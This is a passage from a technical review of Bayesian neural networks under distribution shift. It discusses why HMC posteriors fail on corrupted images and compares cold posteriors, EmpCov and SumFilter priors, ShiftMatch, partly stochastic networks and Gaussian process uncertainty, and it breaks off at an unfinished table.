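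If an input is zero in every training example, however, the sum in the formula vanishes and the input's weight keeps its full prior variance, so dead pixels affect mean-field inference as they affect HMC. The formula also implies that this variance would shrink if preprocessing turned black into a non-zero constant. A routine choice of image scaling could therefore change how robust the method is.

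Izmailov and colleagues tested mean-field inference on the fully connected digit classifier. The first column of their table is labeled "CIFAR-10", but the experiment used MNIST, and HMC's score in that column matches its score on clean digits.

| Test digits | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
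| Change of scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The Gaussian noise result fits the theory well. Mean-field inference avoids most of the unconstrained directions but not the dead pixels, and it scores between MAP and HMC. On motion blur and changes of scale, however, it is not meaningfully better than HMC, which suggests that the unconstrained directions do not explain the gap between HMC and MAP on those two corruptions.

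Mean-field inference beats MAP by 18 points on brightened images, which is harder to explain. Brightening an image raises the values of its border pixels, so random weights on those pixels should hurt mean-field inference at least a little. Avoiding unconstrained directions can at best bring a method level with MAP, so the lead must have another cause. One possible cause is the training procedure, which draws random weights at every step and so favours solutions that are robust to small disturbances.

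A recent network for three-dimensional shapes may have benefited from this kind of training. Keripale, Thiagarajan and Ghosh (2026), in *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs*, built a classifier whose filters respond consistently when an object rotates. Each filter is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, and the researchers gave the weights a mean-field posterior. On ModelNet10, a collection of computer models of everyday objects, the network outperformed its ordinary counterpart by up to 6.17% when the inputs contained added Gaussian noise.

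This is a real gain from a variational method under the corruption that hurts HMC most, but two details limit what we can conclude from it about Bayesian averaging. First, Keripale and colleagues multiply the penalty for distance from the prior by 0.00001. If the fit term is an average over examples, that weight would suit a training set of 100,000 shapes, but ModelNet10 has fewer than 5,000. The prior therefore has much less influence than Bayes' rule would give it. Second, by default the network predicts with the mean weights and draws samples only to estimate uncertainty. If the noise tests used that default, the gain came from training with random weights and involved no averaging.

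The variational result on CIFAR-10 photographs has a similar complication. In April, Izmailov and colleagues started the Gaussian's means at the weights of a trained network, gave each weight an initial variance of 0.01, a twentieth of the prior variance, and then trained for 300 passes through the data. Some of the method's robustness may come from this starting point rather than from the Gaussian's shape.

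### Langevin sampling, the unexplained success

The June analysis of approximate methods covers ensembles, SWAG, dropout and variational inference, but not stochastic-gradient sampling, which had the best scores on corrupted photographs. For the April experiment, a short calculation casts doubt on the obvious explanation that these samplers never move far from where they start.

In the standard Langevin update, each step of size $\varepsilon$ moves the weights by $\varepsilon/2$ times an estimated gradient of the log posterior and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\varepsilon$. Along an exactly unconstrained direction every training example has zero gradient. It makes no difference which examples are in the batch, so the usual error from using batches disappears. Only the prior and the added noise remain:

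$$v \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha^2}\right)v + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

In the long run, $v$ has variance $\alpha^2$, almost exactly as under the prior. The influence of its starting value fades over about $2\alpha^2/\varepsilon$ steps. Izmailov and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha^2 = 1/5$, which gives 400,000 steps, or roughly 780 passes through the data at 512 batches per pass. They discarded the first 1,000 passes and sampled for another 9,000.

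If their code followed the standard update, the Langevin samples should have had nearly the same random weights along these directions as the HMC samples. Kim and colleagues found that consecutive samples from such a method lie close together, but many small moves can still cover a large distance.

Langevin sampling kept 78.8% accuracy on corrupted photographs. Izmailov and colleagues observed that its behaviour across the individual corruptions resembled that of deep ensembles more than that of HMC. Errors from the finite step size and small batches don't easily explain this robustness, because the researchers expected them to make the samples more spread out, which should make a network less robust.

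Exactly constant directions may be too rare in photographs to matter much, and HMC may fail there through directions that are only nearly constant, where the two samplers can differ. Alternatively, the individual HMC samples may be worse classifiers for a separate reason. The researchers suggested in April that HMC draws networks from a region where they fit the training data clearly worse than ordinarily trained networks do. Comparing the first-layer weights of both sets of samples along the low-variance components of image patches would help decide between these explanations. For now, the evidence that unconstrained directions explain HMC's failure is much stronger for digits than for photographs.

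### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior raises the whole posterior to a power above one:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \left[p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)\right]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

Setting $T = 1/100$ is equivalent to counting every training example a hundred times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by a hundred. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the MAP estimate.

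Interest in cold posteriors began with results on ordinary test data. According to Izmailov and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks need cold posteriors, because the average at $T = 1$ was less accurate than a single trained network. This challenged the case for Bayesian neural networks, since the correct posterior should not need adjusting if the model and the prior are reasonable.

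Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with and without augmentation and with two kinds of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
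| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling adds about four points with augmentation and removes two to three without it, whichever normalisation the network uses. This fits the view that the usual way of adding augmentation undercounts the data and cooling compensates for this. On film reviews, where the researchers sampled with HMC and used no augmentation, $T = 1$ gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than any warmer or colder setting they tried.

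Cooling can help on corrupted inputs even without augmentation. Along an unconstrained direction, the cold posterior is still Gaussian, but its variance is $T\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha^2$. In the earlier example of 100 dead pixels under strong noise, random weights disturbed each neuron's input by a standard deviation of 3. This falls to 0.3 at $T = 1/100$ and to about 0.1 at $T = 1/1000$, which is small compared with the signal from a clean digit.

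The first test was consistent with this. On digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3, a single trained network scored nearly 60%, while an individual HMC sample at temperature $T = 1$ scored about 20%. Neither averaging the samples nor changing the scale of the prior eliminated the difference. At $T = 1/1000$, HMC did about as well as the trained network. Izmailov and colleagues expected cooling to also make HMC much more robust on corrupted photographs.

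Izmailov and colleagues' June experiments supported this only for noise. With the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a temperature of 1/100 improved accuracy on the noise corruptions but only marginally overall. On digits, it helped with some kinds of noise, lowered accuracy on the brightness and stripe corruptions, and left the average across all corruptions about the same. Further tests with two prior variances and three temperatures gave similar results.

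Cooling shrinks the random weights along unconstrained directions by the same factor whatever the corruption. If those weights were the main reason that HMC does badly on brightened digits, cooling should have improved that score, as it did the score on noisy ones. It did not, which suggests that much of the loss on brightness comes through weights that the data do constrain. However, cooling also makes the samples more alike, so averaging them cancels less of their error, and this could hide a modest improvement from shrinking the random weights.

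Using a cold posterior may be sensible, but it does not fix exact inference under shift, because HMC at a low temperature samples accurately from a distribution that the researcher has deliberately moved towards the MAP estimate. Its success against noise therefore supports the view that the standard posterior causes the problem.

### Newer samplers that start from trained networks

Since 2021, researchers have greatly reduced the compute needed for posterior sampling by starting each chain from a trained network. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) trains an ordinary deep ensemble, then runs one chain from each member. The chains use microcanonical Langevin dynamics, in which the particle moves at constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to adjust its settings and leave the starting peak, then 10,000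 steps to collect samples.

On ordinary test data, the method performs well. A network with about 62,000 weights correctly classified 92.5% of test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, compared with 91.8% for the deep ensemble. On tabular data, the method matched or beat an earlier ensemble of chains based on a self-tuning form of HMC, and it ran eight or nine times faster on the larger datasets.

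Sommer and colleagues do not aim for exact sampling and leave out the accept-or-reject step. They acknowledge that this omission, the short chains and the trained starting points "will induce a bias in the sampling distribution". Their measure of mixing within each chain also stayed well above the usual thresholds.

A year later, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) presented a version for larger networks in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*. It computes each gradient on a small batch and uses the resulting error in place of the random noise that the sampler would otherwise add. This error is larger in some directions than others, which biases the samples, so the improved version rescales the weights to even it out. A further safeguard cancels any step with an unusually large energy error. The rescaled sampler reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with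 a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million weights, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble of the same size.

The main experiments in both papers test the samplers on held-out data from the same source as the training data, so they do not show how the methods handle corruption. Even a good result on corrupted images might be due only to the trained starting points.

The constant speed of these samplers makes it possible to estimate how far they could have moved from there. In the ResNet-18 experiment, each chain took 15,000 steps in all, and the version without rescaling had an initial step size of 0.015. If the step size stayed near that value, the chain could travel a distance of at most

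$$15{,}000 \times 0.015 = 225$$

in weight space. The prior had a variance of one for every weight, so a typical draw from it lies about $\sqrt{11.2 \times 10^6} \approx 3{,}350$ from zero. If most weights have roughly their prior spread under the exact posterior, as they did in the 2021 HMC samples, the chain could cover less than a tenth of the distance to a typical posterior sample. Its weights along unconstrained directions would still be close to those of the trained network.

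This limit does not apply to the rescaled version, which Sommer and colleagues recommend. Rescaling lengthens the steps for weights whose gradients vary little from batch to batch, and weights on dead inputs are an extreme case. The rescaled version might therefore spread out along unconstrained directions much faster than the plain one, which could make it less robust to noise, even though it scores better on familiar images.

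Scores on images like the training data cannot show whether a sampler has reached the posterior. The projection test from the digit experiments would be more informative. If a sampler's weights vary much less than the prior along the low-variance components of the training images, it has not reached the posterior, however well it predicts. Running the same chains for longer and testing them on noisy images at intervals would show whether they become less robust as they approach the posterior.

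## Priors and corrections designed to restore robustness

If randomly sampled weights cause the failure on corrupted inputs, changing the model should help even when the accuracy of inference stays the same. In June 2021, Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a prior computed from the training images. Others have since corrected the signals inside networks that HMC had already sampled, or kept most of the weights fixed.

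As the digit experiments showed, changing only the shape or width of the usual prior does not close the gap. Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors all assign the same distribution to every pixel's weights, so they spread the weights on a border pixel as widely as those on a pixel in the middle of the digit.

### A prior shaped by the training images

The EmpCov prior, short for "empirical covariance", narrows only the directions that varied little in training. Suppose preprocessing has centred the inputs, so that each pixel averages zero over the training set. The covariance matrix of the inputs is then

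$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

and the weights into each first-layer neuron get the prior

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scale factor, not the standard deviation it stood for earlier, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the covariance matrix invertible. The other layers keep their ordinary Gaussian priors.

Now take a direction $p$ of length one along which every training input has the same value, $x_i^\top p = c$. Then

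$$\Sigma p = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top p) = \frac{c}{n-1}\sum_i x_i = 0$$

because the centred inputs sum to zero. The prior variance of the weights along $p$ is therefore $p^\top(\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)p = \epsilon$.

The posterior along $p$ still equals the prior because the training data don't constrain the weights in that direction, but the prior is now very narrow. In the earlier example of 100 dead pixels under strong noise, random weights added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each neuron's input. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a value chosen for illustration, this falls to $\sqrt{100 \times 0.0001 \times 9} = 0.3$.

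Photographs rarely have exactly constant directions, so how the prior treats nearly constant ones also matters. Along a principal component with training variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$, so the prior narrows gradually as the training variance falls. For a convolutional network, Izmailov and colleagues compute $\Sigma$ from image patches of the filter's size rather than from whole images.

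Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe EmpCov as equivalent, when $\epsilon$ is negligible, to keeping the standard prior and multiplying every input by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ before it enters the network. This multiplies each principal component by its own standard deviation, so a component with a standard deviation of 10 ends up with 100, and one with 0.1 ends up with 0.01. EmpCov therefore suppresses components that varied little in training.

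EmpCov is computed from the training inputs without using the labels, whereas empirical Bayes tunes the prior to fit the labels. Izmailov and colleagues make this distinction in reply to the objection that a prior cannot be computed from the training data. A classifier models the labels given the inputs, so its prior may depend on the inputs. Zellner's g-prior, from 1986, is a precedent in regression that also uses the covariance of the inputs.

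This reply answers the mathematical objection, but the prior still depends on which images someone happened to collect. If a researcher computes $\Sigma$ from the first half of a dataset, trains on that half and then updates on the rest, the result differs from computing $\Sigma$ from the whole dataset and training on all of it. An ordinary prior would give the same result either way.

### Gains and failures of EmpCov

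EmpCov improved the Bayesian average on most corruptions for both the fully connected digit classifier and the small network for CIFAR-10 photographs. The gains were largest under noise and on images from other collections. Its overall accuracy was close to that of a deep ensemble of ten networks. On corrupted photographs, EmpCov was the only Bayesian variant in the study that consistently matched the ensemble on log-likelihood and calibration error.

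This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the first layer's prior changed while the sampler and architecture stayed the same. It also strengthens the case that the explanation holds for photographs, where the earlier evidence was mostly indirect.

The convolutional digit classifier benefited less. EmpCov raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It made little difference under brightness and fog corruptions, and slightly reduced accuracy under stripe corruption.

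On photographs, the Bayesian average with EmpCov still performed worse than MAP under the contrast corruption. Lowering the contrast pulls an image's pixels towards their average, which shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels. The directions that EmpCov suppresses are mostly these differences. A prior that protects against large values along these directions is therefore unlikely to help much here, so the remaining gap probably has another cause.

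Shift-MNIST, where ten added pixels reveal the class only in training, shows a different weakness.

| Method | Accuracy, fully connected | Log-likelihood, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional | Log-likelihood, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | −0.53 | 48.6% | −2.21 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | −0.53 | 73.0% | −1.04 |
| Bayesian, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | −0.60 | 64.3% | −1.33 |
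| Bayesian, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | −1.15 | 64.4% | −1.45 |

With the fully connected network, EmpCov is less accurate than the standard prior and has a much worse log-likelihood. The misleading pixels vary a lot in training, so they dominate the largest principal components, and EmpCov allows large weights on them. When the pixels lose their signal at test time, the predictions shift more than under the standard prior.

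EmpCov assumes that the inputs that vary most also matter most. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on many kinds of wallpaper. The wallpaper could account for most of the variance. EmpCov would then restrict the weights that recognise digits more than those that respond to the wallpaper pattern.

One way to loosen this assumption is to use a prior that depends only on the rank of each component, with the variance of the $i$th component proportional to $\lambda^i$ for $\lambda$ below one. On the digit corruptions, a fast decay helped against Gaussian noise and zigzag lines, whereas a slow decay was better for translation and fog. The best prior therefore depends on the corruption, which a user with only training data does not know in advance.

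### Brightness, fog and the sum of a filter's weights

Brightness and fog defeat EmpCov because they raise the average value of the pixels, by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations respectively. Suppose a corruption adds the same amount $c$ to every pixel. Away from the edges of the image, a filter with weights $w_{ab}$ then changes its output everywhere by the same amount:

$$\text{conv}(w, x + c) = \text{conv}(w, x) + c\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}$$

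If the weights have a large negative sum, a brighter image can push the filter's output below zero at every position. The ReLU then sets all of these values to zero, so later layers lose the feature.

The digit network has 5-by-5 filters and a prior variance of 1/100 per weight. Under the prior, the sum of a filter's 25 weights has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25/100} = 0.5$. The brightness corruption therefore shifts a filter's output by a typical amount of $1.44 \times 0.5 = 0.72$, upward for some filters and downward for others.

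EmpCov does little about this because overall brightness is not a constant direction. Background patches are completely black and patches inside thick strokes are mostly white, so brightness varies widely across the training patches and the prior on the sum stays wide. This fits the earlier finding that a cold posterior, which shrinks the weights along unconstrained directions, did not help on brightened digits.

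The SumFilter prior deals with the sum directly. It multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace density that peaks where the weights of a filter sum to zero:

$$p(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \alpha^2 I) \times \text{Laplace}\left(\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\ \Big|\ 0, \gamma^2\right)$$

A filter whose weights sum to zero responds only to differences within a patch, so making the whole image brighter leaves its output unchanged.

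With this prior on the first layer, the convolutional digit network matched or beat MAP on all the MNIST-C corruptions except impulse noise and the corruption that leaves only edges. The prior did not help under the added Gaussian noise, but EmpCov did. In the fully connected network, which has no filters, a version of the prior improved results only on brightness and fog.

Izmailov and colleagues designed SumFilter after seeing which corruptions EmpCov failed on. SumFilter's success on those same corruptions confirms their diagnosis but is weak evidence that the prior would help with an unforeseen shift. The prior is also a disadvantage in tasks where overall brightness helps identify the class, because it discourages filters from measuring brightness.

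### Correcting networks that HMC has already sampled

A new prior requires new samples, which is a serious obstacle when one HMC sample takes an hour on 512 chips. Wang and Aitchison avoided this with ShiftMatch, a correction that adjusts the activations between layers at test time and leaves the sampled weights unchanged. They could therefore apply it to the ResNet-20 samples from April 2021.

Let each row of $H_{\text{test}}$ hold the features, or signals at one layer, for one image in a batch of test images. ShiftMatch transforms them in four steps:

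1. Subtract the batch's average features, which gives $\tilde{H}_{\text{test}}$.
2. Multiply by the inverse square root of the batch's covariance $C_{\text{test}}$, so that the features have a variance of one in every direction.
3. Multiply by the square root of the training features' covariance $C_{\text{train}}$.
4. Add the average training features $M_{\text{train}}$.

As a formula, this is

$$\tilde{H}_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\, C_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

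After these steps, the test batch has the same mean and covariance as the training data. When $H_{\text{test}}$ is the training set, the steps cancel and leave it unchanged. The correction therefore doesn't change the likelihood of the training labels or the posterior, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the old posterior samples.

If a feature was constant in training, its direction is unconstrained and its training variance is zero, so the third step multiplies any noise along that direction by zero. The weights along it are still random, but they receive no signal.

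The correction is less effective in directions where both image and noise contribute. Suppose the image contributes a variance of 4 in one direction and the noise adds 9. ShiftMatch scales the total of 13 back down to 4, which leaves 1.2 from the image and 2.8 from the noise. The later layers receive a signal of normal size, but most of its variance still comes from the noise.

Blur is easier to correct because it weakens the fine detail in every image by the same factors, so ShiftMatch can restore each level of detail to its usual strength. Wang and Aitchison show that the correction would remove Gaussian blur perfectly given unlimited images whose statistics are the same everywhere in the frame.

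A full covariance matrix over all channels and positions would be too large for a convolutional network. Wang and Aitchison treat each channel separately and build its covariance from one matrix for the rows and another for the columns. This approximation worked better than estimating the whole matrix for each channel, presumably because there are fewer numbers to estimate.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ShiftMatch added on CIFAR-10-C, compared with the same networks without it. The last column shows the gain from a simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel.

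| Networks | ShiftMatch, intensity 1 | ShiftMatch, intensity 3 | ShiftMatch, intensity 5 | Mean and variance only, intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 2.8 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| HMC | 5.2 | 12.8 | 24.6 | 21.9 |

Averaged over all five intensities, ShiftMatch gains 14.0 points for HMC and 6.6 for the ensemble. Adding these gains to the 2021 averages of 70.9% and 77.0% puts HMC at about 85% and the ensemble at about 84%. Wang and Aitchison call ShiftMatch perhaps the first Bayesian method to convincingly outperform plain deep ensembles, but an ensemble with ShiftMatch does about as well as HMC with it.

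These results show that, with the same weights and better-scaled signals, the 2021 samples' averaged predictions are as accurate as an ensemble's, so the samples were not simply poor at recognising corrupted photographs.

These results also complicate the explanation based on constant input directions. Correcting only the input images improved on plain HMC but did much worse than correcting the features at every layer. Matching only the mean and variance of each channel gave HMC 21.9 of the 24.6 points, without singling out any direction within an image. Much of the damage to the photograph network therefore seems to come from signals that reach later layers with the wrong size or average. Random first-layer weights could produce such signals, but so could weights deeper in the network.

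Wang and Aitchison compared ShiftMatch with EmpCov on corrupted digits, using the small convolutional network from the June study. ShiftMatch had the best average over 15 corruptions, ahead of EmpCov, the standard prior and an ensemble of 50 networks. It did poorly on translated digits because the four steps cannot reverse a change in a digit's position.

The comparison is uneven because ShiftMatch uses information that the other methods lack. It needs a batch of test images that share the same corruption. A hospital with a new scanner could collect such a batch, but a car that drives into fog must respond to the first foggy image. When half the images in each batch were clean and half corrupted, accuracy still improved for all three kinds of network, but by less.

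The method also needs statistics of the training data, but these can be estimated from similar images. Using 2,000 photographs from a separate collection made to resemble CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy only slightly. For an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, 10,000 of the 1.28 million training images were enough. The extra computation is modest, with a batch of 10,000 images taking 1.85 seconds instead of 1.15.

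HMC with ShiftMatch was the most accurate method on corrupted photographs, but deep ensembles without ShiftMatch had the lowest calibration error. Wang and Aitchison caution that the two calibration errors are hard to compare. A more accurate model makes fewer predictions at intermediate confidence, so the calibration estimates for those bins are noisier.

### Networks with few random weights

*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2022) also avoids randomly sampled weights, by putting the randomness on the network's units instead. Each unit's output is multiplied by its own random number, while every weight has a single value learned with weight decay. The weight on a dead pixel goes to zero, and zero times a random number is still zero, so the problem doesn't arise.

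Trinh and colleagues also argued that random multipliers inside the network improve robustness because they change later signals much as a corrupted input would, so training with them resembles training on corrupted images. To make these implicit corruptions more varied, they added a term to the training objective that rewards a wide spread of multipliers. Mathematically, this gives a "hot" posterior, the opposite of the cold posteriors that help ordinary Bayesian networks under noise.

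A wider spread helped up to a point, and the best spread was wider for more severe corruptions. The spread that worked best on corrupted images reduced performance on clean ones. On CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, node-based networks had the lowest error and the best log-likelihood on corrupted images, ahead of a cyclical stochastic-gradient sampler, a training method that seeks flat minima, and SWAG. SWAG did best on CIFAR-10.

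Node-based training took about four times as long as SWAG. The benchmark also can't show how much of the gain came from fixed weights and how much from training with noise, because the other methods did not use comparable noise in training.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, varied the share of random weights. They trained a small MAP network on tables of measurements, then ran HMC on some of its weights and kept the rest at their trained values. They started with the largest weights and gradually added smaller ones to the sampled set.

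On test data from the same source as the training data, sampling more weights improved the predictions at first and then made little difference. To test on shifted data, the researchers sorted each table by one input and held out the middle tenth. On this held-out data, sampling more weights improved the predictions at first and then made them worse.

The explanation predicts this pattern. MAP sets weights along unconstrained directions close to zero, so a method that samples the largest weights first samples these last. However, the weights sampled last may also include many that slightly affect the fit, and the experiment did not separate the two groups.

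For corrupted photographs, Sharma and colleagues used approximations that need less computation. One was the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained network's weights using the curvature of the loss. It had a slightly better log-likelihood with only the first and last layers random than with every layer random, despite having 900 times fewer random weights. SWAG also did better when only the input layer and the first block of layers were random.

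A random first layer was harmless with SWAG and the Laplace approximation, even though the trouble with HMC begins there, because both methods have some protection. SWAG's approximate posterior is very narrow along unconstrained directions. The Laplace experiment replaced the network with a version that is linear in its weights, and averaging in a linear model gives the same class scores as MAP. The photograph results therefore support using fewer random weights with these approximations but do not test whether doing so would help exact inference.

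Sharma and colleagues also argued that fully random networks are not inherently more correct than partly random ones. They proved that a wide enough network with fixed weights and just $n$ random biases can approximate any continuous distribution over $n$ outputs. When they re-examined the three HMC chains from April 2021, they found that all three predicted the same class for 90% of clean photographs but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Resampling the networks within one chain gave over 94% agreement, so the difference can't be due to too few samples per chain. The chains had explored different functions, and the average on those corruptions was further from exact than the overall 14% disagreement suggests.

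### Confidence about features that never varied

EmpCov, node-based networks and deep ensembles all make a model nearly ignore features that never varied in training. One objection is that this makes the model confident where it has no evidence. As in linear regression, that confidence is a mistake only if the feature affects the label.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has one feature that was constant throughout training. A test input differs from that constant by 3, and its other features give a score of 2 in favour of the first class. The score has a standard deviation of 3 under a standard prior with variance one, and 0.03 under EmpCov with $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The last two columns give the expected log-likelihood when the feature has no effect and when its true weight is −2, which lowers the score to −4.

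| Prior | Probability of first class | Feature has no effect | Feature has weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0.72 | −0.44 | −1.26 |
| EmpCov | 0.88 | −0.37 | −2.09 |

A noisy border pixel is an example of the first case. People know that a speck in the corner doesn't change which digit an image shows, and EmpCov builds in that knowledge. The second case could arise if a hospital trained a model only on adults and then used it for a child, because age may well change the diagnosis even though it never varied in training.

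EmpCov gains 0.08 when the feature is irrelevant and loses 0.83 when it matters. With these numbers, EmpCov is the better choice only if the chance that the feature matters in this way is below about one in twelve. That chance is close to zero for noise at the border of an image. In a neural network, the standard prior also lowers accuracy, which is another reason to prefer EmpCov.

Unlike EmpCov, Zellner's g-prior gives large weights to features that vary little, because its covariance is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Every direction therefore has the same influence on the output. Wang and Aitchison suspect that the g-prior suits data whose informative features have very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative.

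Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from an example like the hospital's, in which a constant feature begins to vary at test time. They argue that the model should become less certain, and they let the prior depend on the test input to achieve this. With two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability that weights $\theta$ give the first class for training input $x_i$, and $p_*$ the probability for the test input $x_*$. Their prior then becomes

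$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x_*) \propto p_*(1 - p_*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1 - p_i)$$

Each factor is largest at a probability of 0.5, so weights that give 0.99 for the test input count only 4% as much as weights that give 0.5, all else equal. One extra factor changes little along directions that thousands of training examples constrain, but it is the only factor that restricts the weights along an unconstrained direction.

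In the example above, this prior would give an averaged probability of exactly 0.5. The expected log-likelihood would be −0.69 whether or not the feature matters, which is better than the other two priors if it does and worse if it doesn't. Even a tiny deviation would have the same result, because the training data don't limit how large the weight on the constant feature can be. Taken literally, the rule would make a linear digit classifier's prediction completely uncertain if one border pixel had a faint speck.

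In practice, Slavutsky and Blei approximate the posterior. A second network receives the test input and outputs a Gaussian over the main network's last-layer weights, while the earlier layers stay fixed. Since shifted data are usually unavailable during training, they train the second network on many small random samples of the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance. But a feature that is constant in the training set is also constant in every sample, so the samples never include the kind of shift that motivated the method.

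Slavutsky and Blei's method was more accurate than three others that estimate uncertainty from an input's distance to the training data. The tests on corrupted photographs covered two kinds of blur and a change of contrast. Of the 5,000 training images, 10% had the same corruption as the test images, so the network was trained on the shift it was tested on, unlike the networks in the 2021 experiments. The method's accuracy under a corruption absent from training remains unknown, and Slavutsky and Blei did not compare it with HMC or EmpCov.

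## Exact inference in infinitely wide networks and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A model that misclassifies a corrupted image could still be useful if its uncertainty showed that the image was unfamiliar. Many researchers expected this of Bayesian neural networks, because networks that agree on the training data should disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, tested this on infinitely wide networks, where the posterior for regression can be computed exactly, without sampling error. With common activation functions, even the exact uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs.

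### From a wide network to a Gaussian process

A network with one hidden layer of $H$ units has output $f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j h_j(x)$, where $h_j(x)$ is the output of unit $j$. If the prior treats all weights as independent with mean zero and gives each $v_j$ a variance of $\sigma_w^2/H$, the network's output is a sum of many small, independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. By the same reasoning, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) credits this result to Radford Neal. Later researchers extended it to deeper networks.

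The kernel of this process is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[h(x)\,h(x')\right]$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the prior variance of the bias. The architecture enters only through this kernel. If the label noise is Gaussian, the earlier formulas for Gaussian process regression give the posterior exactly.

The Gaussian process limit requires a prior that narrows as the layers get wider. The ResNet-20 experiment gave every weight the same variance whatever the width, so the Gaussian process does not directly describe that posterior. D'Angelo and Henning ran HMC on a one-dimensional regression with both kinds of prior. Both models fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it differed greatly.

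### How the kernel determines where uncertainty rises

D'Angelo and Henning measure uncertainty as the standard deviation of $f$ across the posterior, that is, how much the functions disagree. They avoid the uncertainty of the final prediction because an ambiguous image can have an uncertain label without being unfamiliar. At a test input $x_*$, the earlier formula for the variance can be written as

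$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i), \qquad \beta_i(x_*) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\right]_{ij} k(x_*, x_j)$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is how much the training data reduce it. The labels do not appear, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie.

With the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, the prior variance is one everywhere, and only training inputs that are near relative to the length scale $\ell$ reduce it. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, compare this reduction, which is a sum over training inputs, to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common an input is by adding up small bumps centred on the training inputs. On this reading, uncertainty is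 roughly a constant minus the density of the training data.

The comparison is loose because the coefficients $\beta_i$ can be negative for this kernel, although D'Angelo and Henning state in their appendix that they never are. For example, with $\ell = 1$, training inputs at 0 and 1 and a test input at 3, the coefficient for the training input at 0 is about $-0.1$. The sum is never negative, so the data still cannot increase the variance.

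A ReLU network with one hidden layer has a very different kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\left(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\right)$$

Here $k_0(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x^\top x'/d$ is the kernel of a linear model with $d$ inputs, and $\cos\theta = k_0(x,x')/\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}$. The prior variance grows with the length of $x$, and the covariance depends on an angle instead of a distance.

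To illustrate the consequences, suppose the only two training inputs are $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$, the noise variance is 0.02, and $\sigma_b^2 = \sigma_w^2 = \ell = 1$. The table gives the posterior standard deviation of $f$. The last three inputs are each a distance of 2.83 from the nearest training input.

| Test input | Linear kernel | ReLU kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
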